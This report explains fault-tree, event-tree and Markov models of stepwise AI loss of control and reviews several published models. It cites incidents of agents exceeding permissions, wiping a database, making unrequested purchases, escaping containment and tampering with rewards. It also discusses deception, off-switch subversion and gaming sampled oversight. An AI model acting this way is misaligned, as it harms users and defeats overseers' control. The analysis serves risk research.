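# Time-Dependent Risk Models of Escalating AI Loss of Control

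## Loss of control as a sequence of steps

Loss of control over an AI system means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. This can happen all at once or in steps. In the stepwise case, a system first gets access that nobody approved, then uses it to make its position harder to undo, and some time later nobody can control it. People have chances to notice and stop the system along the way, so the outcome depends partly on whether they or the system act faster. Engineers who study nuclear plants have long faced the same problem with accidents that unfold in stages, and they developed many of the methods for modeling the timing of such sequences.

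*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a small real case in which an AI agent escalated, though without any lasting loss of control. The agent took the word "continue" as permission to install software. It went from changes inside one project to changes across the whole machine, and then attempted operations that need administrator rights, without checking at any of these boundaries whether it had permission. The lead researcher did not notice until twelve minutes in, then asked what it was installing and told it to stop, and it did. Some 18 hours later, a second agent, whose job was oversight, found an unauthorized package and removed it. That clean-up missed most of the damage. A forensic review days after the event found 107 unauthorized directories and a damaged registry that no longer listed 17 of the agent's original skills.

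### Definition and degrees

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe the situation must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, sets a higher bar, requiring that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

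The two definitions can classify the same incident differently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, give the example of a coding AI that wiped a production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The EU wording, read literally, covers this incident, but the other definition does not, because people easily regained control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report seems to include intermediate cases. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, it covers cases where regaining control is expensive as well as cases where it is impossible.

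Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what researchers describe when they write about loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, only 12 of which had enough detail for anyone to estimate the economic damage. They placed those 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Interrupting it includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting the process it has already set off. They compare this to catching a row of dominoes mid-fall, and standing the fallen pieces back up does not count as interruption.

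They settle on three degrees. Deviation covers events that cause some harm but that people can contain easily and cheaply. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which is the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event. Examples include the wiped database and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

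Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People manage to take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and human extinction is the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None fell into deviation, which is why Stix and colleagues argue that deviation should not count as loss of control.

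Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) acknowledges that the boundaries are rough. A bigger weakness, at least for anyone interested in timing, is that it does not estimate persistence separately. Stix and colleagues used one estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, so all 12 scenarios sit on the diagonal of their graph. A mild event that is very hard to stop, or a terrible one that is over in an hour, would be plotted in the wrong place. The label "bounded loss of control" is also easy to misstate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) shortens it to high severity and low persistence, which omits the difficulty of containment.

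Uuk and colleagues also graded 19 empirical studies and called the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade is a rating of evidence quality, not a probability, and it covers systems available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities for AI safety, likewise describes assessing this risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

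Several works argue that control is lost gradually. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", because people may be unable to say when it happened. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts an older view, in which a system either is or is not under human control, with one in which control erodes by degrees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual emergence the most likely form. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses "sub-LOC" for the intermediate condition in which oversight has degraded but there is still a straightforward way to restore it. If these works are right, a risk model needs stages, which are the conditions a system passes through on the way to loss of control, and escalations, which are moves from one stage to a worse one.

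### Fault trees and event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineering practice of listing accident sequences and estimating how likely and how harmful each one is. It developed around nuclear power. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its first full-scope use was the *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains that analysts first choose the outcome they want to prevent, such as damage to the reactor core. They then list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. For each initiating event, they work out which combinations of failures cause the bad outcome, calculate the probability of each combination, and add up the probabilities of those that lead to the same outcome. They mainly use two kinds of diagram for this.

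An event tree runs forward from a starting event through yes-or-no branches to the possible outcomes. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* illustrates it with a parachute jump. The starting event is the leap from the plane. The jumper survives if the main chute works, or if it fails and the reserve chute works, and dies if both fail. The probability of each of these three paths is the product of the probabilities along it.

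A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Boeing and Bell Labs developed the technique around 1960 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons, according to NASA. In the parachute diagram, the fault tree for the reserve chute's failure lists causes that include a tangled chute, a broken rip cord and a dead battery.

Analysts join causes with OR where any one of them is enough to produce a failure, and with AND where all must happen together. Suppose a company has two alarms for unapproved access, and each misses one case in ten. If one alarm is enough to trigger a response, the company misses an intrusion only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the company responds only when both alarms sound, it misses an intrusion when either fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Both calculations assume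 that the alarms fail independently. An intruder who edits the log that feeds both alarms would defeat them together, and the NRC notes that analysts pay special attention to such shared failures.

The diagrams fit together: the event tree lays out the sequence, and a fault tree can supply the probability at each branch.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI system has gained access that nobody approved (stage 1). It may then set up a persistent foothold, such as a hidden account that survives a restart (stage 2), and from there it may go on to loss of control. If nobody acts, stage 1 lasts 5 days on average and stage 2 lasts 10. In each stage, people notice and act after 3⅓ days on average. All of these numbers are invented.

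A fixed event tree needs one probability for each branch. In this example, the system escalates from stage 1 with probability 0.4 and from stage 2 with probability 0.25. These probabilities follow from the day counts if each event is equally likely to occur at any moment, the simplest assumption in a Markov model.

```
Stage 1: unapproved access
|
|-- people interrupt (0.60) ---------> stopped in stage 1    0.60
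|
`-- system escalates (0.40)
    |
    Stage 2: persistent foothold
    |
    |-- people interrupt (0.75) -----> stopped in stage 2    0.30
    |
    `-- system escalates (0.25) -----> loss of control       0.10
```

The probability of loss of control is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. People stop the sequence in stage 1 in 60% of cases and in stage 2 in another 30%. In stage 1, people need 3⅓ days on average and the system needs 5, but the system still finishes first in 40% of cases because the times vary.

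The 0.10 is a probability given that unapproved access has already happened. To get a rate per year, an analyst multiplies it by the number of times the starting event occurs per year. If a company expected such access once every two years, it would expect 0.05 losses of control a year, or one every twenty years. According to the NRC's glossary, people use probability and frequency interchangeably, although a probability has no unit and a frequency is always per unit of something, such as a year.

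### What the tree leaves out

The tree does not represent how long anything takes. If everything in the example happened a thousand times faster, the diagram and the 0.10 would be the same, so neither shows whether control is lost on day 3 or day 30.

The analyst also fixes the order of events beforehand, which *Dynamic Event Tree Branching*, from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, lists as a basic limitation. The diagram would have no path for a system that established a foothold first and then used it to gain wider access.

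Each stage has a single branch for interruption, but a real team gets another chance to interrupt with every log review and every unusual bill. Some of these chances will be much better than others.

In a tree, interruption also ends the sequence permanently. If people revoke the system's access and it regains access a week later with a password they overlooked, the sequence should return to stage 1, but a tree's branches cannot lead back to an earlier stage. Sandia mentions the same difficulty with systems that move between states several times.

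Finally, the tree uses the same 0.25 no matter how the system reached stage 2. A system that took over the logs during stage 1 should be harder to notice in stage 2 than one that only guessed a password. An analyst could add branches for this case, so the fault is more in this small tree than in event trees in general. Many published estimates of AI risk also multiply fixed probabilities, which raises the same question of whether the later probabilities depend on the earlier ones.

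Siu points out in *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, an opinion paper for NRC staff, that conventional analyses do consider time, for instance when they estimate whether operators can restore power soon enough after an outage, but lack an explicit model of how the system behaves over time. Likewise, the probabilities 0.4 and 0.25 in the example already reflect the day counts, but the tree has no input for response time. If the company hires a night shift and halves its response time, somebody has to work out new probabilities separately.

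### Hazard, absorbing state and intervention window

Time-dependent models usually describe how fast things happen with the hazard, which is the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time, or at the next attempt, given that it has not happened yet. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, compares the hazard to a speedometer reading. A car may be going 45 miles an hour at one instant and a different speed the next. When the hazard is used for machine failures, the current rate counts only machines that have not yet failed.

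If the hazard in stage 1 of the example is constant, an average wait of 5 days means a hazard of 0.2 a day. In stage 2 it is 0.1 a day, and the hazard of interruption is 0.3 a day in both stages. These rates only approximate daily probabilities. A steady 0.2 a day gives about an 18% chance of escalation within the first day if nobody intervenes. Hazards can also change over time. A system might spend four days exploring, with almost no chance of escalating, and then become very likely to escalate on the fifth. The average wait could still be 5 days, but a team that usually responds by day 3 would let this system escalate far less often than the 0.4 probability calculated from constant hazards. In nuclear engineering, "hazard" has a different meaning. The NRC's glossary defines it as a source of harm, such as an earthquake.

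An absorbing state is one that the model never leaves once it enters. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, describes this as a probability of 1 of remaining in the state. In the example, loss of control is absorbing, and stages 1 and 2 are not. The tree in effect treats "stopped" as absorbing too, an assumption that a relapse would break. Making loss of control absorbing is also a choice, and it suits the strict degree, where nothing can be undone. In the bounded degree, people eventually regain control, so a model of that degree should include a transition out of loss of control, however slow.

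The intervention window is the time during which noticing and acting can still prevent the next escalation or the final loss of control. In the example, the window for preventing a foothold lasts 5 days on average, and the window for preventing loss of control lasts 15 days on average if nobody acts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the work in an intervention window into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and adds that a warning sign can trigger automatic limits or a precautionary shutdown before anyone understands the cause. In the worst case, where an AI system actively resists control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* expects the window to be small and to last only while the system still depends on computers and networks that people can identify.

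The time available to intervene can run out before anyone is able to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and AI agents, found no timely intervention in 60 of 695 cases. In 54 of the 60, people regained control only after the agent had begun or finished something consequential. All 695 are cases in which something went wrong, so these figures don't measure how often people intervene successfully. Even when people do stop an agent, they may be too late to prevent some of its actions. In the "continue" incident, stopping the agent after twelve minutes did not prevent the installation.

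## Fixed-probability models of AI loss of control

Three published models apply fault trees and event trees to loss of control over AI. The chance of an event does not depend on how long anything takes in any of them. They differ a great deal in where their numbers come from, and the oldest has none.

### Takeoff as either fast or slow

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for one much-discussed scenario. In it, people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software. This starts a takeoff, a series of increasingly intelligent successors ending in an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect. That AI gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world completely, and uses it to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

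Barrett and Baum put catastrophe at the top of their tree and loss of control one layer down, where the AI gains its advantage. They assume for the sake of the analysis that losing control of humanity's future is not itself a catastrophe, and they acknowledge that others could disagree.

In Barrett and Baum's model, six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe to happen: superintelligence through takeoff must be possible, people must build a seed AI, containment must fail, people must fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI must not make them safe by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on them. Barrett and Baum took this structure from the published literature, drawing heavily on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Each event is either true or false, so the model shows which combinations of events lead to catastrophe but doesn't estimate the risk. They gave no probabilities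 because many of the parameters were too uncertain to quantify without much more research.

Takeoff speed affects containment. A hard takeoff is rapid, "with no opportunity for human intervention", while a soft takeoff is slow enough for people to step in. Either can happen through more hardware, faster hardware or better software. The diagram also shows where interventions could help. Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces, is linked only to the soft takeoff routes, since even enhanced people could not keep up with a hard takeoff. Training the AI toward safe goals while it grows also requires a soft takeoff.

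Barrett and Baum acknowledged that they did not know whether safety measures built in before takeoff and measures taken during it can replace each other, or whether AI safety needs both. They therefore marked the connection between them "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. Their text is also unclear about how containment fails. They first write that it fails if people fail to limit the takeoff *or* fail to contain the resulting superintelligence, then restate this as a case where both happen. If each failure had an independent probability of 0.5, containment would fail with probability 0.75 under the first reading and 0.25 under the second.

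Whether a takeoff counts as hard or soft also depends on how quickly people can respond. A three-month takeoff is soft for a laboratory that can halt its computers within a day, but hard for a group of governments that needs six months to agree on a response. Because the tree doesn't include durations, an analyst would have to decide by hand when a faster AI or a slower response turns a soft takeoff into a hard one.

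### A narrow interval around 12.8%

A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at one central event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) puts loss of control at the center and estimates its probability by 2070. The model includes six threats: recursive self-improvement, power seeking, deceptive alignment (an AI that behaves well only until it can safely stop), loss of corrigibility (an AI that no longer accepts correction), subversion of the off switch, and malicious misuse. Each threat has two or three barriers that could stop it, such as sandboxing or red-team testing.

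The model multiplies the probability of each threat by the probability that each of its barriers fails. For deceptive alignment, the most likely values give 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027. The six products add up to about 12.4%.

The paper then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 1,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each input has a low, a most likely and a high value, and each run draws a new number from that range. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

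The inputs come from books, reports and expert surveys, but are often only loosely based on them. The paper has no direct source for its estimate that sandboxing has a 50% to 70% chance of failing, and infers it from informal games in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk a guard into letting it out. One starting point for the 18% probability of power seeking is a survey in which the median expert put the risk of extinction at 5%.

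The interval is narrow largely because of two modeling choices, rather than because of how much anyone knows about AI. First, the chosen ranges are fairly narrow, with most barriers varying by 10 percentage points either side of the middle value. Second, the model draws its 23 threat and barrier values independently, so high draws for some tend to cancel low draws for others. For example, alignment techniques are a barrier against three threats, and in a single run they can be strong against one and weak against another.

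Errors in these inputs are likely to be correlated. If experts are too optimistic about alignment techniques, they are too optimistic in all three places. Setting every input to the bottom of its range gives about 4%, and setting them all to the top gives about 30%. Even the paper's sensitivity test, which moved only the six threat probabilities together, gave results from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the published interval.

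The interval does not include uncertainty about the model's structure. Every run uses the same six threats, treats them as mutually exclusive and assumes that one barrier's failure does not affect the others. But an AI that deceives its overseers would presumably also be more likely to subvert its off switch. The paper states these assumptions and calls the result robust only under them. More runs would make the 12.8% more precise but would not correct errors in the assumptions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the warning "garbage in, garbage out" to Monte Carlo simulation.

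The paper also reports an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if people lose control, and presents this as a sign that mitigation mostly works. But the score is low mainly because the formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, so it is poor evidence of how well people would cope if they did lose control. The listed values give about 1.8 with that factor and about 14 without it, which exceeds the ten-point scale because the model adds up six consequences.

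The only time in the model is the 2070 deadline, so it cannot show whether most of the risk falls in the 2030s or the 2060s. It also cannot show the effect of a slower response, because redundant kill switches fail 60% of the time whether staff use them after a minute or a week. An analyst could raise the 60% to represent a slower response, but the model provides no way to calculate the increase.

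### Five stages multiplied together

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) built the model in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* after AI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They multiplied the probabilities of five stages of such an incident: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score (reward hacking), escapes containment, obtains usable access, keeps that access, and avoids detection until it has an effect outside.

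The probability of each stage comes from an equation. Agent capability, for example, raises the probability of each of the first four stages, while weak monitoring raises the probability of keeping access and of avoiding detection. Ozer and colleagues chose all the coefficients and the distributions from which each run draws its inputs themselves, and fitted none of them to data. They simulated 100,000 runs for each of four sets of controls.

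Putting the average value of every input into their equations shows how the stages combine:

| Stage | Weak controls | Layered controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Containment escape | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Usable access | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Persistence | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Detection failure | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| **All five** | **0.021** | **0.002** |

The simulated figures are somewhat higher, at 2.5% for weak controls and 0.3% for layered ones, because capability varies from run to run and a very capable agent does better at four stages at once. Strong network isolation alone gave 1.9%, and strong monitoring alone gave 1.1%. Monitoring probably helps more partly because it appears in two of the equations, while isolation appears in only one.

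Ozer and colleagues say that the percentages have meaning only within the model and that readers should rely on the comparison between controls. To test that comparison, they randomly changed every coefficient by up to 25%, 300 times, and layered controls came out safest every time. This result was almost inevitable, because a weaker control always raises the risk in these equations and a 25% change cannot reverse that. The size of the risk reduction, which ranged from 74% to 98%, is more informative.

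They also compared their 2.5% with an experiment in which language models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%). The experiment measured a different event in a different setting, and its rate is about 18 times lower, so it supports the 2.5% only weakly.

Two of the model's stages depend on time, but its equations contain no durations. Persistence means that the agent keeps its access "long enough to continue", and detection fails if nobody stops the agent before it affects the outside world. If agents worked ten times faster and alerts reached staff no sooner, the agents could do far more before anyone responded, but the model would still give 2.5%. It also treats an alarm that comes a second too late the same as one that comes a month too late. A company could not use the model to work out how much faster its security team would need to be.

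### When fixed probabilities are enough

Fixed models have advantages. Touzet and colleagues argue that even rough numbers help people rank scenarios, find the steps where a safeguard would do the most good, and see which uncertain inputs deserve more research. The models are also easy to run, and the bowtie paper's simulation ran in Microsoft Excel. Anyone with the published inputs can redo the calculations, which is how the problem with the bowtie's severity score can be found.

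Fixed-probability models are adequate when the outcome depends on whether something works, not when. For example, an agent that searches an entire test environment will find a valid password if there is one, regardless of its speed. These models also remain adequate if the AI system and the people speed up by the same factor.

Fixed probabilities become wrong when only the system's speed or only people's response speed changes. If the system in the invented example became twice as fast while people responded at the same rate, its hazard of escalation would rise to 0.4 a day in stage 1 and 0.2 in stage 2, and the hazard of interruption would stay at 0.3. It would escalate from stage 1 with probability 0.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.57 and from stage 2 with probability 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The probability of loss of control would rise from 0.10 to about 0.23, as it would if people took twice as long to respond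 instead. Because AI systems are improving quickly, analysts would often have to update a tree with fixed probabilities.

Fixed-probability models also face objections unrelated to timing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman, et al., 2026) points out that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance, which suits machines with well-understood parts better than AI systems that work in open-ended environments. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham, et al., 2026) adds that there is no established way to divide loss of control into measurable steps, that no catastrophic case has happened, and that tests of what AI models tend to do are still too immature to supply the numbers. Time-dependent models face the same objections and need even more inputs, so they are worth the extra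 work only where delays affect the answer.

Some safety programs make their most important decisions without using probabilities. According to Touzet and colleagues, the US Navy's SUBSAFE program certifies submarines only on evidence that people can check, such as measurements and tests. It excludes probabilistic risk assessments from certification because nobody can verify them.

### Studying failures of control instead

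System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies hazards without estimating their probabilities. It assumes that accidents occur when a system goes outside the limits its controllers should enforce, which can happen even when every part works as intended.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies STPA to AI in four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who can act on what and what feedback they receive. Next, they identify control actions that would be unsafe. Finally, they work out why each might occur.

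A control action can be unsafe in four ways. People may fail to take it when they should, take it when they should not, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. In the invented example, the action is revoking the system's access. Staff might never revoke it, or might cut off a harmless system. They might revoke it on day 6, after the system has created its hidden account. Or they might revoke it promptly but restore it a day later, before anyone has found the account. The example's event tree has no branch for that last mistake.

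According to the paper, wrong timing and wrong duration will probably be especially hard to prevent, because AI systems can act so much faster than people. People who can't react in time have to act on predictions, and their predictions about a complex AI may be poor. Controls can also decay slowly. A long period without accidents makes organizations complacent, and people keep relying on an outdated picture of what the system can do. This decay may not include anything that looks like the starting event an event tree requires, so the paper recommends regular audits to catch it.

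Its worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chat messages. Human controllers check samples of the agent's decisions and can change its settings or take it out of service. STPA identifies several ways this oversight could fail. Testing and approval may delay new settings while suspects switch to new code words. An agent that can predict which messages the controllers will sample may behave well only on those.

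Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent working inside an AI company, whose controls they reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe action they identified was commanding the agent to stop only after it had produced harmful output. They traced this to slow decision procedures and to warnings that arrive late or get lost. The documents describe a monitoring lag of 30 minutes, and Anthropic and OpenAI both review agent sessions after they end, so a warning may arrive after the company has merged the agent's code.

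Analysts using STPA can draw different control structures from the same facts and find different hazards. The December 2025 paper covers only a simple arrangement in which people control a system containing an AI. It leaves out self-improving systems and groups of interacting agents, and it is not known whether the method works for superintelligent AI. STPA also doesn't estimate how much each safety measure would reduce the risk, so a company can't use it to decide whether to spend its money on a night shift or a faster approval process. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because, without data from inside the companies, any numbers would look better founded than they were.

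Touzet and colleagues treat hazard analysis and probability as compatible. They list STPA with fault trees and event trees as a way to build scenarios, and argue that people should build scenarios with later estimation in mind. STPA can show where a delay matters, and an analyst can then try to measure that delay. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI companies report the time between an alert and an intervention. None of the three fixed-probability models takes this time as an input.

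## Markov and semi-Markov models

A Markov model takes people's response time as an input. It places the system in one of several states and assumes that the next move depends only on the present state, not on how or when the system reached it. The invented example has four states: unapproved access (stage 1), a persistent foothold (stage 2), stopped, and loss of control. Its inputs are constant daily hazards of 0.2 for escalation from stage 1, 0.1 for escalation from stage 2, and 0.3 for interruption at either stage.

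### From branch probabilities to days

When events with constant hazards compete, the probability that each happens first is proportional to its hazard. Dividing the escalation hazard by the total hazard in each stage gives the event tree's probabilities, 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, which multiply to the same overall risk of 0.10.

Analysts usually write these probabilities as a transition matrix. Each row is a state the system might be in now, and each column is a state it might move to next.

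| Now in | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stopped | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Stage 2** | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Stopped** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Loss of control** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two rows with a 1 on the diagonal are the absorbing states.

Unlike an event tree, the matrix can include relapses. Suppose half of all interruptions are temporary and the system returns to stage 1. From stage 1, the system now escalates with probability 0.4, starts stage 1 again with probability 0.3 and stops for good with probability 0.3. From stage 2, it reaches loss of control with probability 0.25, falls back to stage 1 with probability 0.375 and stops for good with probability 0.375.

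To add up all the possible loops, analysts take Q, the part of the matrix that covers only stages 1 and 2, and calculate the fundamental matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

```
Q = | 0.3    0.4 |        N = | 1.82   0.73 |
    | 0.375  0   |            | 0.68   1.27 |
```

Each entry of N is the expected number of visits to a stage before the sequence ends. A system that starts in stage 1 visits stage 2 an average of 0.73 times. Each visit leads to loss of control with probability 0.25, so the overall probability is 0.73 × 0.25 ≈ 0.18. This is nearly double the original 0.10 because interruptions are unreliable. If no interruption ever held, loss of control would be certain.

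The transition matrix counts moves, not days. To bring in time, analysts use the generator, a matrix of hazards in which each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that state. Without relapses, the rows for the two stages are:

| Now in | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stopped | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Stage 2** | 0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

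Each column shows how fast the probability of being in that state changes. The probability of being in stage 2, for example, grows at 0.2 times the probability of being in stage 1 and shrinks at 0.4 times its own value. Solving these equations gives the probability of loss of control by day t:

```
P(loss by day t) = 0.10 − 0.5 e^(−0.4t) + 0.4 e^(−0.5t)
```

The same method gives the results for a system that escalates twice as fast, and for a case in which nobody ever interrupts:

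| | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| System twice as fast | 0.027 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.229 |
| Nobody interrupts | 0.009 | 0.155 | 0.400 | 1.000 |

The event tree gave only the value in the last column of the first row. The other columns are useful to a company that can act on a schedule. If the company reset every account on day 5 and this reliably ended any intrusion, it would prevent about a third of the losses in the original example, but only about a fifth if the system were twice as fast.

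In the original example, the sequences that end in loss of control take 4.5 days on average, while an undisturbed system would take 15. People interrupt most of the slow sequences, so the ones that finish tend to be fast. An organization that studied only its actual losses of control would overestimate how quickly such systems usually escalate.

### When the hazard is not constant

Under a constant hazard, a team that has missed an intrusion for six days is exactly as likely to notice it today as a team on its first day. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains in its background section that only a constant hazard is memoryless in this way. Real systems and teams probably are not memoryless. An agent may need several days to explore a network before it can do anything, and a security team may review its logs every Monday.

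In a semi-Markov model, the time spent in each state can follow any distribution, and the clock restarts whenever the system enters a new state. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) uses such models to predict how long software takes to run, and makes the common assumption that the probabilities do not depend on the calendar date or on how many moves have already happened.

*Estimation of Semi-Markov Multi-state Models* (2020) compares two ways to set up the model. In the first, analysts specify where the system goes next and then how long each kind of move takes. Ignoring the durations leaves a matrix of moves called the embedded Markov chain, a term that *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) uses in modeling attacks on computer systems. In the second, analysts give each possible move its own hazard, and whichever move happens first determines the next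 state. The second approach suits loss of control better because a company can change the interruption hazard, for example by hiring a night shift, without changing the escalation hazard.

In a race, the probability that escalation comes before interruption is an integral:

```
P(escalation first) = ∫ f(t) S(t) dt,   for t from 0 to infinity
```

Here f(t) is the probability density of the escalation time, and S(t) is the probability that people have not interrupted by time t. The integral multiplies the chance that the system escalates at each moment by the chance that nobody has stopped it yet, and adds up the results. *Reflection on modern methods* (2021), a statistical paper on competing risks, writes the same probability in terms of hazards. With constant hazards of 0.2 and 0.3, the probability is again 0.4.

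The result changes with the spread of the times, even when their averages stay the same. Throughout this table, interruption takes 3⅓ days on average, and escalation takes an average of 5 days in stage 1 and 10 days in stage 2.

| Escalation time | Interruption time | Escalates from stage 1 | Escalates from stage 2 | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Exactly 3⅓ days | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.138 |
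| Constant hazard | Constant hazard | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| Five random steps in a row | Constant hazard | 0.269 | 0.095 | 0.026 |
| Exactly 5 and 10 days | Constant hazard | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.011 |
| Exactly 5 and 10 days | Exactly 3⅓ days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system escalates at a constant hazard, a perfectly punctual team does worse than an erratic one with the same average response time. Each further day of delay adds less risk than the day before, since the system may already have escalated, so an erratic team's quick responses save more than its slow responses lose. At the opposite extreme, where the system needs exactly 5 days in stage 1 and 10 in stage 2, people lose only when their response takes unusually long, and the overall risk falls from 0.138 to 0.011.

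Other patterns are much worse than any in the table. A system that escalates almost immediately nine times out of ten and otherwise takes 50 days also averages 5 days, but it would beat the team at least 90% of the time. To estimate the risk, an analyst therefore needs to know how often the system is much faster than usual and how often people are much slower, as well as the averages.

The row with five steps comes from a practical way to model memory. *Stable and practical semi-Markov modelling of intermittently-observed data* (2025) approximates common distributions by dividing each state into hidden phases, each with a constant hazard, so standard Markov software can do the calculation. In the example, stage 1 becomes five phases that last one day each on average. *Reliability inference for semi-Markov models based on multiple trajectories* (2026) instead makes the time already spent in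 a state part of the state. "Day 3 of stage 1" and "day 4 of stage 1" then count as separate states, and the model is Markov again.

Neither method makes up for missing data. The 2026 paper points out that if researchers stop observing after a fixed period, their data cannot show how longer waits are distributed. A company that follows every incident for 30 days, for example, cannot estimate how often systems change state after 40 days. The 2025 paper assumes that analysts know when the system entered its first state, but a company may discover unapproved access without knowing when it began. Researchers have begun to estimate Markov chains from the recorded steps of AI agents, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that learning how the hazard changes during a task requires repeated runs of the same task.

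### When the clock should not restart

In the table, the team's 3⅓ days start again when the system reaches stage 2, which makes sense if each stage triggers its own alarm. But if the team is already investigating the first alarm, that work carries over, and the team stops the system 3⅓ days after the first access. The system then has to get through both stages in that time, and the probability of loss of control falls from 0.138 to 0.080.

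The restart can also make a model too optimistic. Suppose that people respond after 1 day in two cases out of three and after 8 days in the other, which again averages 3⅓ days. If response times are independent across stages, the probability of loss of control is 0.096. If instead a team that was slow in stage 1 is also slow in stage 2, perhaps because of a holiday, the probability is 0.158. A semi-Markov model with only these four states cannot represent this dependence because it does not track how long stage 1 took. The analyst would have to add separate states for slow and fast teams.

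Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends copulas for this kind of problem. A copula is a function that links several distributions, so an analyst can choose how each waiting time varies and, separately, how strongly the waiting times depend on each other. Perrier also uses Markov chains with states such as normal operation, partial failure, major failure and repair. Replacing a human step with AI might make partial failures rarer but introduce a direct jump from normal operation to major failure.

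When data are lacking, Perrier proposes borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process. For a warehouse that adopts AI-driven picking robots, an analyst could start with the picking times of older robots and add a small probability of extreme delays, or use the old distribution unchanged and refit it as data from the AI arrive. Either is reasonable for picking times because the warehouse collects new ones every day. For loss of control, there may be no second data point for years, so the estimated risk would depend largely on the shape of the borrowed distribution. In the invented example, changing only the shape moves the risk from 0.011 to 0.138.

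### Whether loss of control is inevitable over time

Stix and colleagues argue that a society exposed to the risk of loss of control for long enough will almost certainly suffer it. They expect AI systems eventually to have, or be able to get, enough access, permissions and capability that only a trigger is missing. They call this a "state of vulnerability". The trigger is a malfunction, either misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a "pure malfunction", which is any other failure to work as intended.

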